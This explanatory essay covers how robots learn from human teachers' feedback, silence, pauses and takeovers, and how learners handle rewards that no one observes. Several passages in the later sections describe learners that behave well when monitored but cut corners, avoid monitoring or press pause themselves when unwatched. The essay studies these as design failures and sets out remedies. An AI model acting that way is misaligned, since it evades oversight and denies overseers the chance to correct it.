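# Pausing, handing over and switching off feedback when teaching a robot, and why risk must override a pause

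## How a robot learns from a person, and what controls the teacher has

In interactive robot learning, a person trains a robot by watching it work and responding to what it does. The person is the teacher, and the learner is the robot, or the program that controls it, while its behaviour is still changing in response to the teacher. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) traces the earliest methods to clicker training, in which a trainer marks a dog's good behaviour with a click, without having to show the dog what to do.

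Few teachers can pay attention to the robot for the whole time they are teaching it. They look away, start another job, or see something they cannot judge. A teacher therefore needs ways to pause the teaching, answer "I am not sure", take over the arm, or stop it. Some of these signals are easy to confuse because the learner receives each of them as a period without feedback. The robot may do something dangerous during that period, so a pause in the teaching should not silence warnings of harm.

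For example, a kitchen robot with one arm is learning to put clean cups on a shelf, plates in a cupboard and knives in a drawer. The teacher has a handset with buttons for "good", "bad", "not sure", "pause" and "stop", and a joystick that takes control of the arm. For the first half hour, the teacher stands next to the robot. Then they turn their back to it to wash the rest of the dishes at the sink, and the robot carries on.

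Home robots are still at an early stage. Tau Robotics rents out cleaning robots at $30 an hour in a San Francisco pilot open to 1,000 households, according to CBS News's *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026). People in Tau's offices steer the robots remotely, according to MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026), and the company uses the footage to train later models.

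### Policy and reward

A policy is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each situation. Researchers usually describe the problem as a Markov decision process. At each time step *t*, the robot is in a state *s*, which covers the arm's position and what the cameras show, and carries out an action *a*. The next state depends on the present state and action and partly on chance, but not on earlier states or actions. The policy, written π(*a* | *s*), gives the probability of each action in each state.

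A reward function *R*(*s*, *a*) attaches a number to each action in each state, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total:

*R*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + γ*R*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + γ²*R*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

Real reward functions can be simple. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, trained robots at the company Physical Intelligence to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Their reward is −1 for every step, except that the last step earns 0 if the attempt succeeded and a large negative number if it failed. A successful attempt therefore scores about minus the number of steps it took, so training pushes the robot to finish the task and to do it quickly. A kitchen robot with this reward that gets a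 plate into the cupboard in 40 steps scores about −40, even if it chipped the plate on the door, unless the person who labels the attempts counts a chip as a failure.

Something has to make the reward favour careful behaviour. *OopsieVerse* (2026), a simulator of household tasks that detects damage to objects, subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to the damage. With that penalty, a policy trained from scratch to place a plate finished the task safely in over 80% of attempts, while the comparison policy almost never did.

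### Three ways of teaching

Most people can recognise a tidy kitchen, but few could write a reward function for one. Interactive methods use that knowledge. Celemin and colleagues replace the reward with a human signal that has two parts at each time step: *h*, the information from the teacher, and *g*, which is 1 if the teacher gave any and 0 if not. The information can be feedback, a demonstration or a correction.

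Feedback requires the least from the teacher, who presses "good" when a cup lands on the shelf and "bad" when a plate scrapes the cupboard door. The teacher has to recognise a good result but doesn't have to be able to steer an arm. But "bad" doesn't show what the robot should have done instead, so Celemin and colleagues consider these methods fragile when teachers make mistakes. One mistaken "bad" can take many later presses to undo. Timing also causes problems because, as Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020) point out in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, a person always responds some time after the action and may be judging one moment or a whole sequence. If the teacher presses "bad" just as the robot lets go of a plate, the fault may be in how it gripped the plate several seconds earlier.

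In a demonstration the teacher performs the task, often by steering the robot's own arm, and the learner copies. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, fits a policy to recorded pairs of states and actions. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), a plain-language account of the same laundry and espresso work, explains that a small error, such as a misplaced gripper, puts the robot in a situation slightly unlike any in the recordings. A bigger error is more likely there, and the errors compound until the task fails. The kitchen teacher never fumbled a cup while demonstrating, so the recordings don't show what to do when a cup is slipping.

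Correction during operation fills this gap. The robot runs its current policy and the teacher steps in when it goes wrong, so the new examples come from situations the robot gets into. In human-gated methods, the teacher decides when to step in and so has to keep watching. In robot-gated methods, the program requests help when its estimate of uncertainty or danger is high. This frees the teacher to do other things, but Celemin and colleagues note that a person whose attention was elsewhere needs time before taking control.

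Many systems combine these methods. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) first steer the robot through a task to collect roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. They use these to train a program that recognises success and supplies the reward. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, then the robot practises while the operator watches with a hand on a 3D mouse, ready to take over. Most tasks, such as pushing a memory card into a computer's motherboard, took between one and two and a half hours to learn. The trained policies succeeded in every test, while policies that only imitated a similar amount of human data succeeded about 50% of the time on average.

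The operators stepped in often at first and less as the robot improved. Luo and colleagues also found that the robot learned faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise left it to explore by itself, so a good teacher spends much of the time without intervening.

### Exploration

A learner that only repeats what has worked before will never find anything better. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi call repeating effective actions exploitation and trying new ones exploration. The kitchen robot may have learned to carry plates one at a time. Carrying two might be quicker, or the robot might drop both. Without a good model of plates and grippers, it can only find out by trying, and nobody has approved the attempt beforehand.

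*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrates the danger with a cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Milder accidents already happen on real robots. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), a turn planned by the controlling program swung the rear of a robot's base into a cabinet, and on another robot an unusual arm posture drove the elbow into a camera. The program turned each accident into a rule for later movements, for instance by checking every turn against the floor area the base sweeps. Robots should learn from accidents this way, but learning a rule only after a collision is tolerable when the result is a scratched cabinet, not when a knife is involved.

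Engineers can limit the damage in advance. Luo and colleagues require a low-level controller safe enough for the learner to try random actions, and for tasks that involve contact they limit the commands that reach the arm. These limits help protect plates, but they do much less about the danger from a knife that the arm has gently set down with its blade over the edge of the counter. The remaining protection is the teacher. Luo and colleagues describe the teacher's takeovers as crucial when the policy is leading the robot into a state it cannot recover from.

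Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the constant vigilance this protection requires limits how long and how widely people can train robots this way, because of fatigue, delay and expense. Their method does without the person. Amin and colleagues collected some practice attempts with an operator ready to intervene and others with the robot working fully autonomously. If the kitchen robot tries something new with one item in twenty and puts away sixty items while the teacher is at the sink, it will make about three untested moves that nobody sees.

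### The teacher's signals

Silence means the teacher gives no feedback after an action and no signal to explain why. A teaching pause is a signal that the teacher will give no feedback for a while. An unsure response means the teacher cannot judge a behaviour or choose between two. In a takeover, the teacher controls the robot directly for a time and then hands back control. A stop ends the robot's motion without showing what it should have done instead.

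| Signal | Does the robot keep moving? | Does it keep learning? | Is anyone watching? | Is there information in it about the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Yes | Depends on the method; some treat silence as data | Unknown | Perhaps, if the teacher was watching |
| Teaching pause | Yes | Not from the teacher; it may still practise against a reward | Perhaps not | None |
| Unsure response | Yes, unless it is waiting for an answer | Yes, but with no "good" or "bad" for this behaviour | Yes, at that moment | Only that the teacher could not judge it |
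| Takeover | Yes, under the teacher's control | Usually, from the teacher's actions | Yes | Usually that it was going badly, and what to try instead |
| Stop | No | It can record the stop | Yes, when the teacher gives the command | Usually that something was wrong, but not what to do instead |

During silence or a teaching pause, the arm keeps moving, and possibly nobody is watching it. A takeover or a stop, by contrast, comes from a teacher who is paying attention at that moment.

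The unsure response has its own button because a forced choice can hide a problem. *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, by Cui, Koppol and colleagues, gives the example of a robot that asks a person to rank two equally bad grasps. If the kitchen robot offers two ways of holding a knife, both by the blade, a teacher who must pick one will add a false preference to the training data.

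In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to take over after the robot had stopped making progress for a while, and its latest action was hardly worse at those moments than at others. Their corrections were often worse than the actions of a well-trained policy. This was a small pilot study, but it casts doubt on any learner that assumes the last action was at fault and copies the correction exactly.

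### What happens when a learner confuses two signals

Silence from the teacher matters during a teaching pause because some methods treat the absence of a correction as a kind of approval. Celemin and colleagues describe two such methods. HG-DAgger assumes that the teacher does not intervene where the robot performs well, and Expert Intervention Learning uses the lack of an intervention as evidence. Both assumptions are reasonable while somebody is watching.

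Suppose the kitchen robot scores each behaviour by the average of its marks, with +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", and counts no comment as "good". The teacher presses "pause" and turns to the sink. While exploring, the robot leaves a knife on the counter with the blade over the edge, which is quicker than opening the drawer. The teacher makes no comment, so the behaviour averages +1 and the robot repeats it. When the teacher turns round, twelve knives lie along the edge and the robot is setting down another. The teacher presses "bad". With twelve "good" marks and one "bad", the average is still 11/13, or about +0.85, and the teacher will have to press "bad" thirteen times in all to bring it below zero.

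A learner that left the pause out of its records would have had no mark for the first knife, and so no reason from the teacher to repeat the move. After a single "bad" its average would be −1. The two learners differ only in how they treat a pause the teacher has announced. The signal *g* alone cannot distinguish a teacher who watched and kept quiet from one who was facing the sink, because it is 0 in both cases. The learner also needs a record of whether the teacher was in a position to respond.

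The opposite mistake does less harm. A learner that treats every silence as a pause discards whatever it might have learned about cups from the silence of a teacher who was watching, so it learns more slowly. Leaving the pause out of the training data protects the policy, but neither way of recording silence moves the knives back from the edge of the counter, where they could hurt someone walking past.

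Recording a stop as a takeover can teach the robot the wrong movement. Amin and colleagues mark every human correction as a good action, which they call reasonable if experts always correct well. Suppose the arm is swinging a knife towards the teacher's elbow and the teacher hits "stop". If the learner files this as a takeover, it records staying still as the right action at that point in the swing. The robot then learns to halt partway, holding the blade out over the counter, when the teacher wanted it to take a safer route to the drawer. Stopping is the right lesson for some robots. Celemin and colleagues describe a navigation method in which the advice "stop" deliberately teaches a speed of zero.

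## What a robot may infer from silence

To learn from silence, a robot must estimate how its particular teacher responds to successes and mistakes, and whether the teacher saw the action.

Dog training shows why silence has no fixed meaning. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) points out that many trainers give a treat for the right behaviour and do nothing about the wrong one. For a dog taught this way, no treat means a mistake. If the trainer only scolds, silence means the dog did the right thing.

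### Approval, disapproval or no information

A learner can take silence as approval, as disapproval or as no information. Policy shaping, which Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced in a paper called *Policy Shaping*, takes it as no information. The method treats each "good" or "bad" as the teacher's opinion on whether the action was the best one in that state. Let *C* be the probability that such an opinion is correct, and let Δ be the number of "good" marks for an action minus the number of "bad" ones. The probability that the action is the best one is then:

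*C*^Δ / (*C*^Δ + (1 − *C*)^Δ)

Suppose the kitchen teacher is right 80% of the time and has pressed "good" twice and "bad" once when the robot put a cup on the shelf. Then Δ = 1, and the probability that this was the right move is 0.8. Another "good" raises it to 0.94. Silence does not change Δ, so if the teacher at the sink says nothing about twelve knives laid along the edge of the counter, the probability for that move stays at 0.5.

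Griffith and colleagues tested the method on two small video games with a simulated teacher. The program also learned from the game's own score, so it could keep improving when the teacher was silent. With a teacher who commented on half the moves and was right 80% of the time, it scored more over 300 games than a program with no teacher.

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested other readings of silence. They showed 26 volunteers five-minute videos of Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats pellets and avoids a ghost. The volunteers could press one key for a good move and another for a bad one, and on average they stayed silent 30% of the time. The researchers trained learners on the same key presses, changing only how each learner interpreted silence. Reading silence as "good" gave the best results.

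The volunteers also judged mirror-image copies of the videos after being told how Pac-Man would interpret silence. Half were told he would take it to mean "no mistake", and half "could have done better". The learner did best by interpreting silence as "good", even when the volunteers had been told it meant "could have done better".

Cederborg and colleagues warn that their videos favoured this reading. The player in the videos sometimes won, while a player moving at random almost always dies. The learner did better when the researchers marked every move in the videos "good", without consulting any teacher, than when they marked every move "bad". At least some of the benefit therefore came from the quality of play in the videos. A kitchen robot trying out a new way to put down a knife can't assume its moves are already good.

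Telling teachers what silence meant did not solve the problem either. On one board, feedback from teachers told that silence meant "no mistake" led to an average score of 447, compared with 462 for teachers given open-ended instructions. On the other board, the scores were 371 and 413.

### A model of when teachers stay silent

In Loftin and colleagues' model, the meaning of silence depends on the teacher. The teacher judges whether the robot's action was the one they wanted, and gets this wrong with probability ε. If the action looks correct, the teacher either stays silent, with probability μ⁺, or presses "good". If it looks incorrect, the teacher either stays silent, with probability μ⁻, or presses "bad".

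When a robot acts correctly and the teacher stays silent, the teacher may have recognized the action as correct but not praised it, or mistaken it for an error but not criticized it. The probability of no feedback after a correct action is the sum of the probabilities of these two cases, and the same reasoning gives the rest of the table.

| | "Good" | "Bad" | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a correct action | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺) | ε(1 − μ⁻) | (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ |
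| After an incorrect action | ε(1 − μ⁺) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁻) | εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ |

Subtracting the lower entry for silence from the upper one gives (1 − 2ε)(μ⁺ − μ⁻). As long as the teacher is right more often than not, its sign depends only on μ⁺ and μ⁻. Silence is evidence that the action was correct if μ⁺ is larger, and evidence of a mistake if μ⁻ is larger. If they are equal, silence carries no information, which is how policy shaping treats it.

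Suppose the kitchen teacher praises most successes and lets most mistakes pass, with ε = 0.05, μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9. The robot puts a mug on the shelf, where it has an even chance of belonging, and the teacher makes no comment. The probability of silence is:

- if the shelf is correct: 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14
- if the shelf is incorrect: 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86

By Bayes' rule, one silence lowers the probability that the mug belongs on the shelf from 50% to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.86) = 14%.

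### How people use silence

To find out how real teachers behave, Loftin and colleagues asked people to train a cartoon dog online. Every two seconds a rat appeared at the edge of the screen, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. Each person could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing, and decided when training was finished.

The researchers sorted the training sessions by how often the user responded. In a balanced session, the user responded to more than half of the correct actions and more than half of the incorrect ones. In a reward-focused session, the user responded to more than half of the correct actions but fewer than half of the incorrect ones, and a punishment-focused session was the reverse. In an inactive session, the user responded to fewer than half of each. Two of the studies used volunteers. For others, the researchers hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website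 for small paid tasks, and sometimes replaced the dog with a robot, a snake or an arrow.

| Strategy | Volunteer sessions | Paid sessions | What silence suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 93 | 446 | Little |
| Reward-focused | 125 | 59 | A mistake |
| Punishment-focused | 6 | 4 | A correct action |
| Inactive | 3 | 10 | Little |

The researchers recruited some of the 105 volunteers through dog-training groups, which probably explains why rewards dominated the volunteers' sessions but not those of the paid users. But punishment-focused teaching was rare in both groups, at 10 sessions out of 746, so a robot that takes silence after an action as approval is relying on a teaching style that few of these teachers used.

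Teachers can also change strategy partway through. In the first volunteer study, users kept to one strategy in 84.7% of sessions, and in 6.9% they moved from reward-focused to balanced. One participant described rewarding every correct move at first and then, as the dog improved, only some. Silence from that person meant "wrong" early in the session but was much less informative later.

### Learning from silence with SABL and I-SABL

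Loftin and colleagues built two learning programs on this model. Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning, or SABL, starts by giving every possible action in a situation the same probability of being right. After each response from the teacher, including silence, it multiplies each action's probability by how likely that response would be if that action were right, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

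Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a running score for each action:

α(*n*good − *n*bad) + β*n*silent

The three counts are how many times a "good", a "bad" or a silence followed the action in that situation. The weight α is ln((1 − ε)/ε), and β is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of silence after a correct action to its probability after an incorrect one. With the numbers from the mug example, α is 2.94 and β is −1.82, so a silence is about 60% as strong as a "bad" as evidence against an action. For a teacher who mostly punishes, β is positive and silence is evidence for the action.

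SABL needs the values of μ⁺ and μ⁻ in advance, while Inferring-SABL (I-SABL) estimates them from the session. Once the buttons have made the right action clear in some situations, the program can compare how often the teacher stayed silent after right and wrong actions in those situations. It then averages over possible strategies, giving more weight to those that fit the record.

In the first volunteer study, SABL assumed a balanced teacher and so ignored silence. The study compared it with two learners that counted reward as +1 and punishment as −1. One of them skipped silences and the other counted each as 0. SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, against 17% and 19% for the other two. Since this version of SABL ignored silence, its advantage came from how it handled rewards and punishments. In *Learning Something from Nothing*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues explain that counting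 silence as 0 gives a learner no clear reason either to keep an action or to change it, because 0 is better than −1 and worse than +1.

The second volunteer study is better evidence that a robot can learn from silence. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the version of SABL that ignored silence. But only 26 people finished training at least one dog, and most of their sessions were reward-focused, the kind in which I-SABL can help most.

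The researchers used simulated teachers to test what happens when the learner is wrong about the teacher's strategy. The learner had to work out which of 192 policies the teacher had in mind on a 15-by-15 grid. The teacher was reward-focused, with the same ε, μ⁺ and μ⁻ as the reward-focused teacher in the mug example. SABL needed 65 steps on average when given the teacher's strategy and 153 when it ignored silence. I-SABL, which had to infer the strategy, needed 69. When SABL was set up for a punishment-focused teacher, it failed to learn the correct policy in most runs because it treated silence after each mistake as approval.

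### When the teacher may not be watching

Loftin and colleagues' model assumes that the teacher judges every action, so it has no term for a teacher who is washing up. It is easy to add one. Let *q* be the probability that the teacher is not watching, in which case silence is certain whatever the robot does. The probability of silence after a correct action becomes *q* + 0.14(1 − *q*), and after an incorrect one *q* + 0.86(1 − *q*). With even prior odds, the probability that the action was correct is:

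(0.14 + 0.86*q*) / (1 + *q*)

Swapping μ⁺ and μ⁻ describes a teacher who ignores most successes and objects to most mistakes. The 0.14 and 0.86 in the formula then change places.

| Probability *q* that the teacher is not watching | Probability the action was correct, if the teacher mostly praises | Probability the action was correct, if the teacher mostly objects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
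| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At *q* = 1, silence carries no information, whatever the teacher's habits. It is dangerous for a learner to assume *q* = 0 when the teacher has gone to the sink. If the teacher mostly praises, the learner takes their absence for disapproval and may give up a good way of stacking plates, which wastes time. If the teacher mostly objects, the learner assigns a probability of 0.86 that a knife on the edge of the counter is in the right place, although nobody has looked at it.

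The error grows with repetition. Each silence multiplies the odds that the move is correct by 0.86/0.14, or about 6, so after three knives the learner puts the probability at 99.6%. But all three silences have the same cause, the teacher's trip to the sink, and the learner has counted it three times. A more careful learner could allow a 50% chance that the teacher was away for the whole run. It would put the probability that the move is correct at 62% after one silence, 62% after three and 55% after ten. The
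probability falls because a teacher who was watching would probably have pressed something by then, so a long silence is evidence that nobody is there.

I-SABL can correct for some kinds of absence without a separate *q*. If the teacher glances away at random for half the session, silence becomes more common after both right and wrong actions. The program's estimates of μ⁺ and μ⁻ move closer together, and it gives silence less weight. But it assumes the teacher keeps the same strategy for the whole session. If a teacher watches closely for half an hour and then turns away, that assumption fails, and the program will interpret the later silence using what it learned in the first half hour, even though the teacher can no longer see the robot.

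The learner therefore needs outside evidence about whether the teacher is paying attention. Attention-modified policy shaping, for example, takes attention into account. A camera is one possible source of this evidence. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recorded the faces of 17 people watching a simulated taxi whose earnings determined their pay. The researchers tried to tell from the recordings which events were good and which were bad. Five of the six researchers did better than chance on average, but only one by a statistically significant margin.

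A teacher who presses nothing may still frown at a badly placed knife. But Cui and colleagues note that people also react to things other than the robot, so the frown might be about a burnt pan. For a kitchen robot, detecting that the teacher has turned their back may be easier and more useful than interpreting a frown.

### Two designs that treat silence as approval

Some systems are designed to treat silence as approval. Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies, or SPARC, gives the teacher a chance to object before the robot acts. In the version that Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2017) tested in *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, the robot looks at the object or place it is about to use and waits two seconds. If the teacher does nothing, the robot goes ahead and the action earns a reward of 0.25. If the teacher chooses a different action,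 the robot does that instead, and the new action earns 0.5 while the rejected one earns nothing.

Senft and colleagues had 40 people, most of whom knew little about robotics, teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. Each person used SPARC for three sessions and an older method, Interactive Reinforcement Learning, for three. With the older method, the teacher rates actions after they happen and can direct the robot's attention to an object, but cannot choose every action. With SPARC, the robot got further through the recipe and made fewer ruinous mistakes, such as putting the spoon in the oven, during training. The median teaching time in the first session was 9 minutes with SPARC and 16 with the older method. By their last session with SPARC, more than half the participants taught the whole recipe without a failure. Thirty-eight of the 40 preferred SPARC.

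These results are good evidence for letting the teacher veto an action before it happens. They are weaker evidence for rewarding silence, because SPARC also gave people full control over the robot, and half of the participants mentioned control when explaining their preference. Still, silence often meant approval in this study. Before ending the training, 37.5% of participants let the robot run through the whole recipe without giving it a command, to check that it was ready.

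That reading depends on the teacher's attention. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that if a teacher misses a wrong action or responds too late, the robot reinforces it and the teacher has to correct it afterwards. They write that the teacher "has to be attentive at all times". In the kitchen, the robot would look at the edge of the counter for two seconds while the teacher rinsed a pan, then put the knife there and record a reward of 0.25. Placing two knives this way would add as much reward as one deliberate correction. When the teacher came back and chose the drawer instead, the drawer's reward would rise by 0.5, but the reward already recorded for the counter would remain.

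Expert Intervention Learning, described in *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020), applies a similar idea to takeovers. In the study, a human expert supervised a learner on real and simulated driving tasks. While the expert leaves the learner in control, the method treats the learner's states and actions as good enough. A takeover marks the state as bad, and the expert's driving shows what to do instead. The method uses both kinds of evidence to constrain the learner's value function, its estimate of how well things will go after each action. Driving that the expert let pass must score as acceptable, and situations that prompted a takeover must score worse.

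Starting from scratch, the learner picked up collision avoidance from a few hundred samples of expert control, or about one minute of driving by the expert. The expert also had to watch the rest of the driving, because the method learns from those stretches too.

It is more natural to read silence as approval here than it was with the cartoon dog. Someone who takes over only to prevent trouble has a μ⁺ close to 1 and a μ⁻ close to 0, so their silence is strong evidence that the driving was acceptable. They also have a good reason to keep watching, because the car may hit something at any moment. But the method depends on them watching and stepping in promptly, since late interventions can make it fail.

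A teacher has less reason to keep watching in a kitchen, because most of what the robot does there is harmless and the teacher has other work to do, such as washing dishes. Either design would therefore need a pause button, and pressing it would make the learner set *q* to 1.

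## Pausing the teaching or switching feedback off

Setting *q* to 1 makes the learner ignore the teacher's silence but doesn't determine what the robot does until the teacher comes back. The designer still has to decide what happens to the learning, the robot's questions and the arm, and a button marked "pause" could affect any of them.

### Three things a pause button can do

Suppose the kitchen teacher presses "pause" and turns to the sink, leaving some cups, a stack of plates and a bread knife in the rack.

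If the button freezes learning, the robot keeps using the policy it had at that moment, which can't get better or worse during the pause. But the robot still explores, because exploration is part of how it chooses its actions, before any update. Unless the designer also switches exploration off, a robot that tries something new with one item in twenty will keep doing so but learn nothing from the results.

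If the button mutes questions, the robot stops interrupting but keeps working, and it may keep learning, perhaps from a reward computed from its camera images. *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* (Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2019) builds short periods like this into its method. After each request for the teacher's attention, the robot must take a set number of actions before it makes another. A robot that was unsure where the bread knife goes is still unsure when muted, but it has to pick a place without asking.

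If the button holds the robot still, the arm stops and the plates stay in the rack. This is usually the safest choice, but not if the arm is holding a knife at elbow height. The robot should therefore put down whatever it is carrying before it stops.

| What "pause" does | Does the arm keep working? | Can the policy change? | What happens to the bread knife? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezes learning | Yes | No | The robot follows its old policy and can still ask |
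| Mutes questions | Yes | Yes, from any reward that doesn't need the teacher | The robot picks a place without asking |
| Holds the robot still | No | Not from new attempts | It stays in the rack |

A teacher can't tell from the word "pause" whether the robot will stop learning, stop asking questions or stop moving. Pausing a music player stops the sound, so a teacher could reasonably expect the arm to stop and let a child into the kitchen. If the arm does stop, a teacher who only wanted quiet would be annoyed to find the plates still in the rack. Labels such as "stop learning", "no questions" and "hold still" would be clearer. The robot could also announce what it will do, for instance keep putting plates away without asking questions. Warnings of harm need a separate channel that stays on when the teacher mutes questions.

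### A reward that exists but stays hidden

If the arm keeps working while feedback is off, the robot acts without anyone judging the results. An ordinary Markov decision process cannot describe this, because the learner receives a reward after every action. In *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) set out to model a household robot whose owner is sometimes out. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, nobody complains, but the spill is just as bad as if the owner were there.

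Their model adds a second process, called the monitor, which controls whether the learner sees the reward. In the kitchen, the monitor is the teacher and the handset. Each time step works like this:

1. The task is in some state, such as "holding a knife, drawer closed". The monitor has a state of its own, such as "teacher watching" or "teacher at the sink".
2. The robot chooses an action in the task. If the design allows, it also chooses an action that affects the monitor, such as calling the teacher over.
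3. The task produces a reward *r*, which depends on the task's state and action and not on the monitor.
4. The monitor either shows *r* to the learner or shows the symbol ⊥, which means "unobserved".
5. The monitor may add a reward or a charge of its own, *m*. Calling the teacher over might cost 0.2.
6. Both states change. The monitor's next state can depend on what the robot did, since a loud crash may bring the teacher back from the sink.

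The robot's goal is to maximize the discounted total of *r* + *m*, including every *r* it never saw. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a supervisor who leaves. The robot stops receiving rewards, but its task stays the same, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if they were there.

Treating missing feedback as late feedback relies on the owner coming home and complaining about the wet floor. Parisi and colleagues point out that the water may dry first, or the robot may learn to spill it only where the owner won't notice. Even when the owner does complain, the robot has to work out which of several hours of actions caused the complaint.

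### Why "unobserved" must not become zero

A learner that needs a number at every step might record ⊥ as 0, which is better than any penalty. Suppose leaving a knife on the edge of the counter scores −10, and putting it in the drawer scores −1 because the drawer takes longer. The learner would record −10 for the edge when the teacher is watching, but 0 when the teacher is at the sink. It will learn to use the drawer when the teacher is watching and the edge when they aren't.

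Parisi and colleagues show the same error with three places in a row, A, B and C. Moving between B and C gives a reward of 1 in one direction and −1 in the other, so a round trip totals 0, which is the best the robot can do. Moving from B to A gives −10 and moving back gives 2, so that round trip totals −8. The robot can ask for monitoring on any move without penalty. If it records ⊥ as 0, it moves to A unmonitored and asks for monitoring on the way back, so it records a total of 2 for each round trip instead of −8.

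They also trained several learners on a grid of nine squares, with a goal worth 1, penalty squares worth −10 and a deduction of 0.2 for each monitored step. The learner that recorded the reward for every unmonitored step as zero walked over the penalty squares unmonitored and asked for monitoring only when about to reach the goal.

Another learner skipped its update whenever the reward was hidden, and it requested monitoring at every step. In a version of the grid where a button switched monitoring on and off, it moved at random whenever monitoring was off, because it had learned nothing about that condition. A kitchen robot built this way would behave unpredictably during every pause, even though it behaved well in front of the teacher.

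A third design solved every version of the grid. It keeps a running average of the rewards it has seen for each action in each state of the task, called a reward model, and uses that average whenever the real reward is hidden. The averages don't depend on whether anyone is watching, so if the teacher has once marked a knife on the edge as −10, the robot still counts it as −10 when the teacher is at the sink.

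Parisi and colleagues prove that this learner reaches the best policy if it explores enough and three conditions hold: the robot can get from any state to any other, the monitor eventually reveals the reward for every action in every state, and the monitor never shows a false reward. Someone teaching a robot in a kitchen can't guarantee the last two, because they never see some of what the robot does and they sometimes press the wrong button.

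### When being watched costs something

The robot can't build a good reward model unless somebody watches it, and watching takes up the teacher's time. If the designer penalizes the robot for using that time, the robot has a reason to avoid being watched.

*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a robot in a corridor with a small coin near its starting point and a large coin at the far end. The robot can see what a coin is worth only if it first pushes a button that turns monitoring on, and it receives a penalty for doing so. Many exploration methods are optimistic, which means they assume an untried action is very good until they observe a lower reward. An optimistic robot walks to the nearer coin, sees no reward and so has no reason to lower its estimate. Next time it goes to the same coin. It expects only a penalty from pushing the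 button, so it never does so and never finds out that the other coin is worth more.

A simple bonus for pushing the button wouldn't quite solve this, because once the robot knows which coin is larger, monitoring only lowers its reward and the best policy is to leave monitoring off. The paper's method therefore separates exploring from earning reward. From time to time, the robot goes to the combination of state and action it has tried least, regardless of the reward it expects there, and this eventually includes pushing the button. It explores when log *t* / *N* is above a threshold, where *t* is the number of steps so far and *N* is how often it has tried that combination. Since log *t* grows slowly, exploration becomes rarer as the counts rise.

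A robot that is penalized for taking up the teacher's attention, and can influence whether it gets any, has a reason to prefer the pause. This is true even where the penalty seems reasonable, as when the robot interrupts someone who is washing up in the kitchen. It might learn to work in the corner the teacher can't see, or to press "pause" itself if the software lets it. With an accurate reward model, the robot would gain only by avoiding the penalty, because a knife on the edge would still count as −10. The danger is that while the model is still wrong, the robot avoids the attention that would correct it. Only the teacher should be able to start a pause, and a penalty for each question is safer than one for every minute the teacher spends watching.

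### Outcomes that nobody will ever see

The robot cannot observe some rewards, however hard it tries. Kazemipour and colleagues mention human supervisors who are never available in the evening. If the kitchen robot lays out the breakfast things every night after the teacher has gone to bed, and somebody else clears them away, the teacher may never judge that work.

Their answer is for the learner to give every outcome it has never observed the lowest possible reward, then look for the policy that does best under that assumption. In their example, a robot can go in three directions. One leads to a snake, one to gold bars, and the third to either another snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The robot can never see the result of the third, so under this method it takes the gold, even if the treasure is there.

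Pure pessimism would also put the robot off rewards that are merely hard to see, so the method sets aside some episodes for trying to observe them. In the remaining episodes, the robot follows its cautious policy. To decide how much effort an unseen reward deserves, the learner estimates the highest chance of seeing it that is still plausible after *n* failed tries:

1 − e^(−*β*/*n*)

The constant *β* sets how sure the learner must be. With *β* = 3, the formula gives the chance of success per try at which *n* failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time. This chance is 95% after one failure, 63% after three, 26% after ten and 10% after thirty, so the reason to keep looking weakens gradually.

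Kazemipour and colleagues tested the method on a grid where some squares carried a penalty of 10 that the robot never saw. Their robot learned to go round these squares to the treasure. The method from *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* kept crossing them, because it started with a random guess about their value and nothing corrected it. The cautious method still worked when monitoring revealed the reward only 5% of the time, although it learned much more slowly. Telling the learner in advance how the monitor worked cut the number of steps it needed by 30% on average. Across 48 benchmark tasks, the cautious method did better than the older one in 43 and about equally well in the other five.

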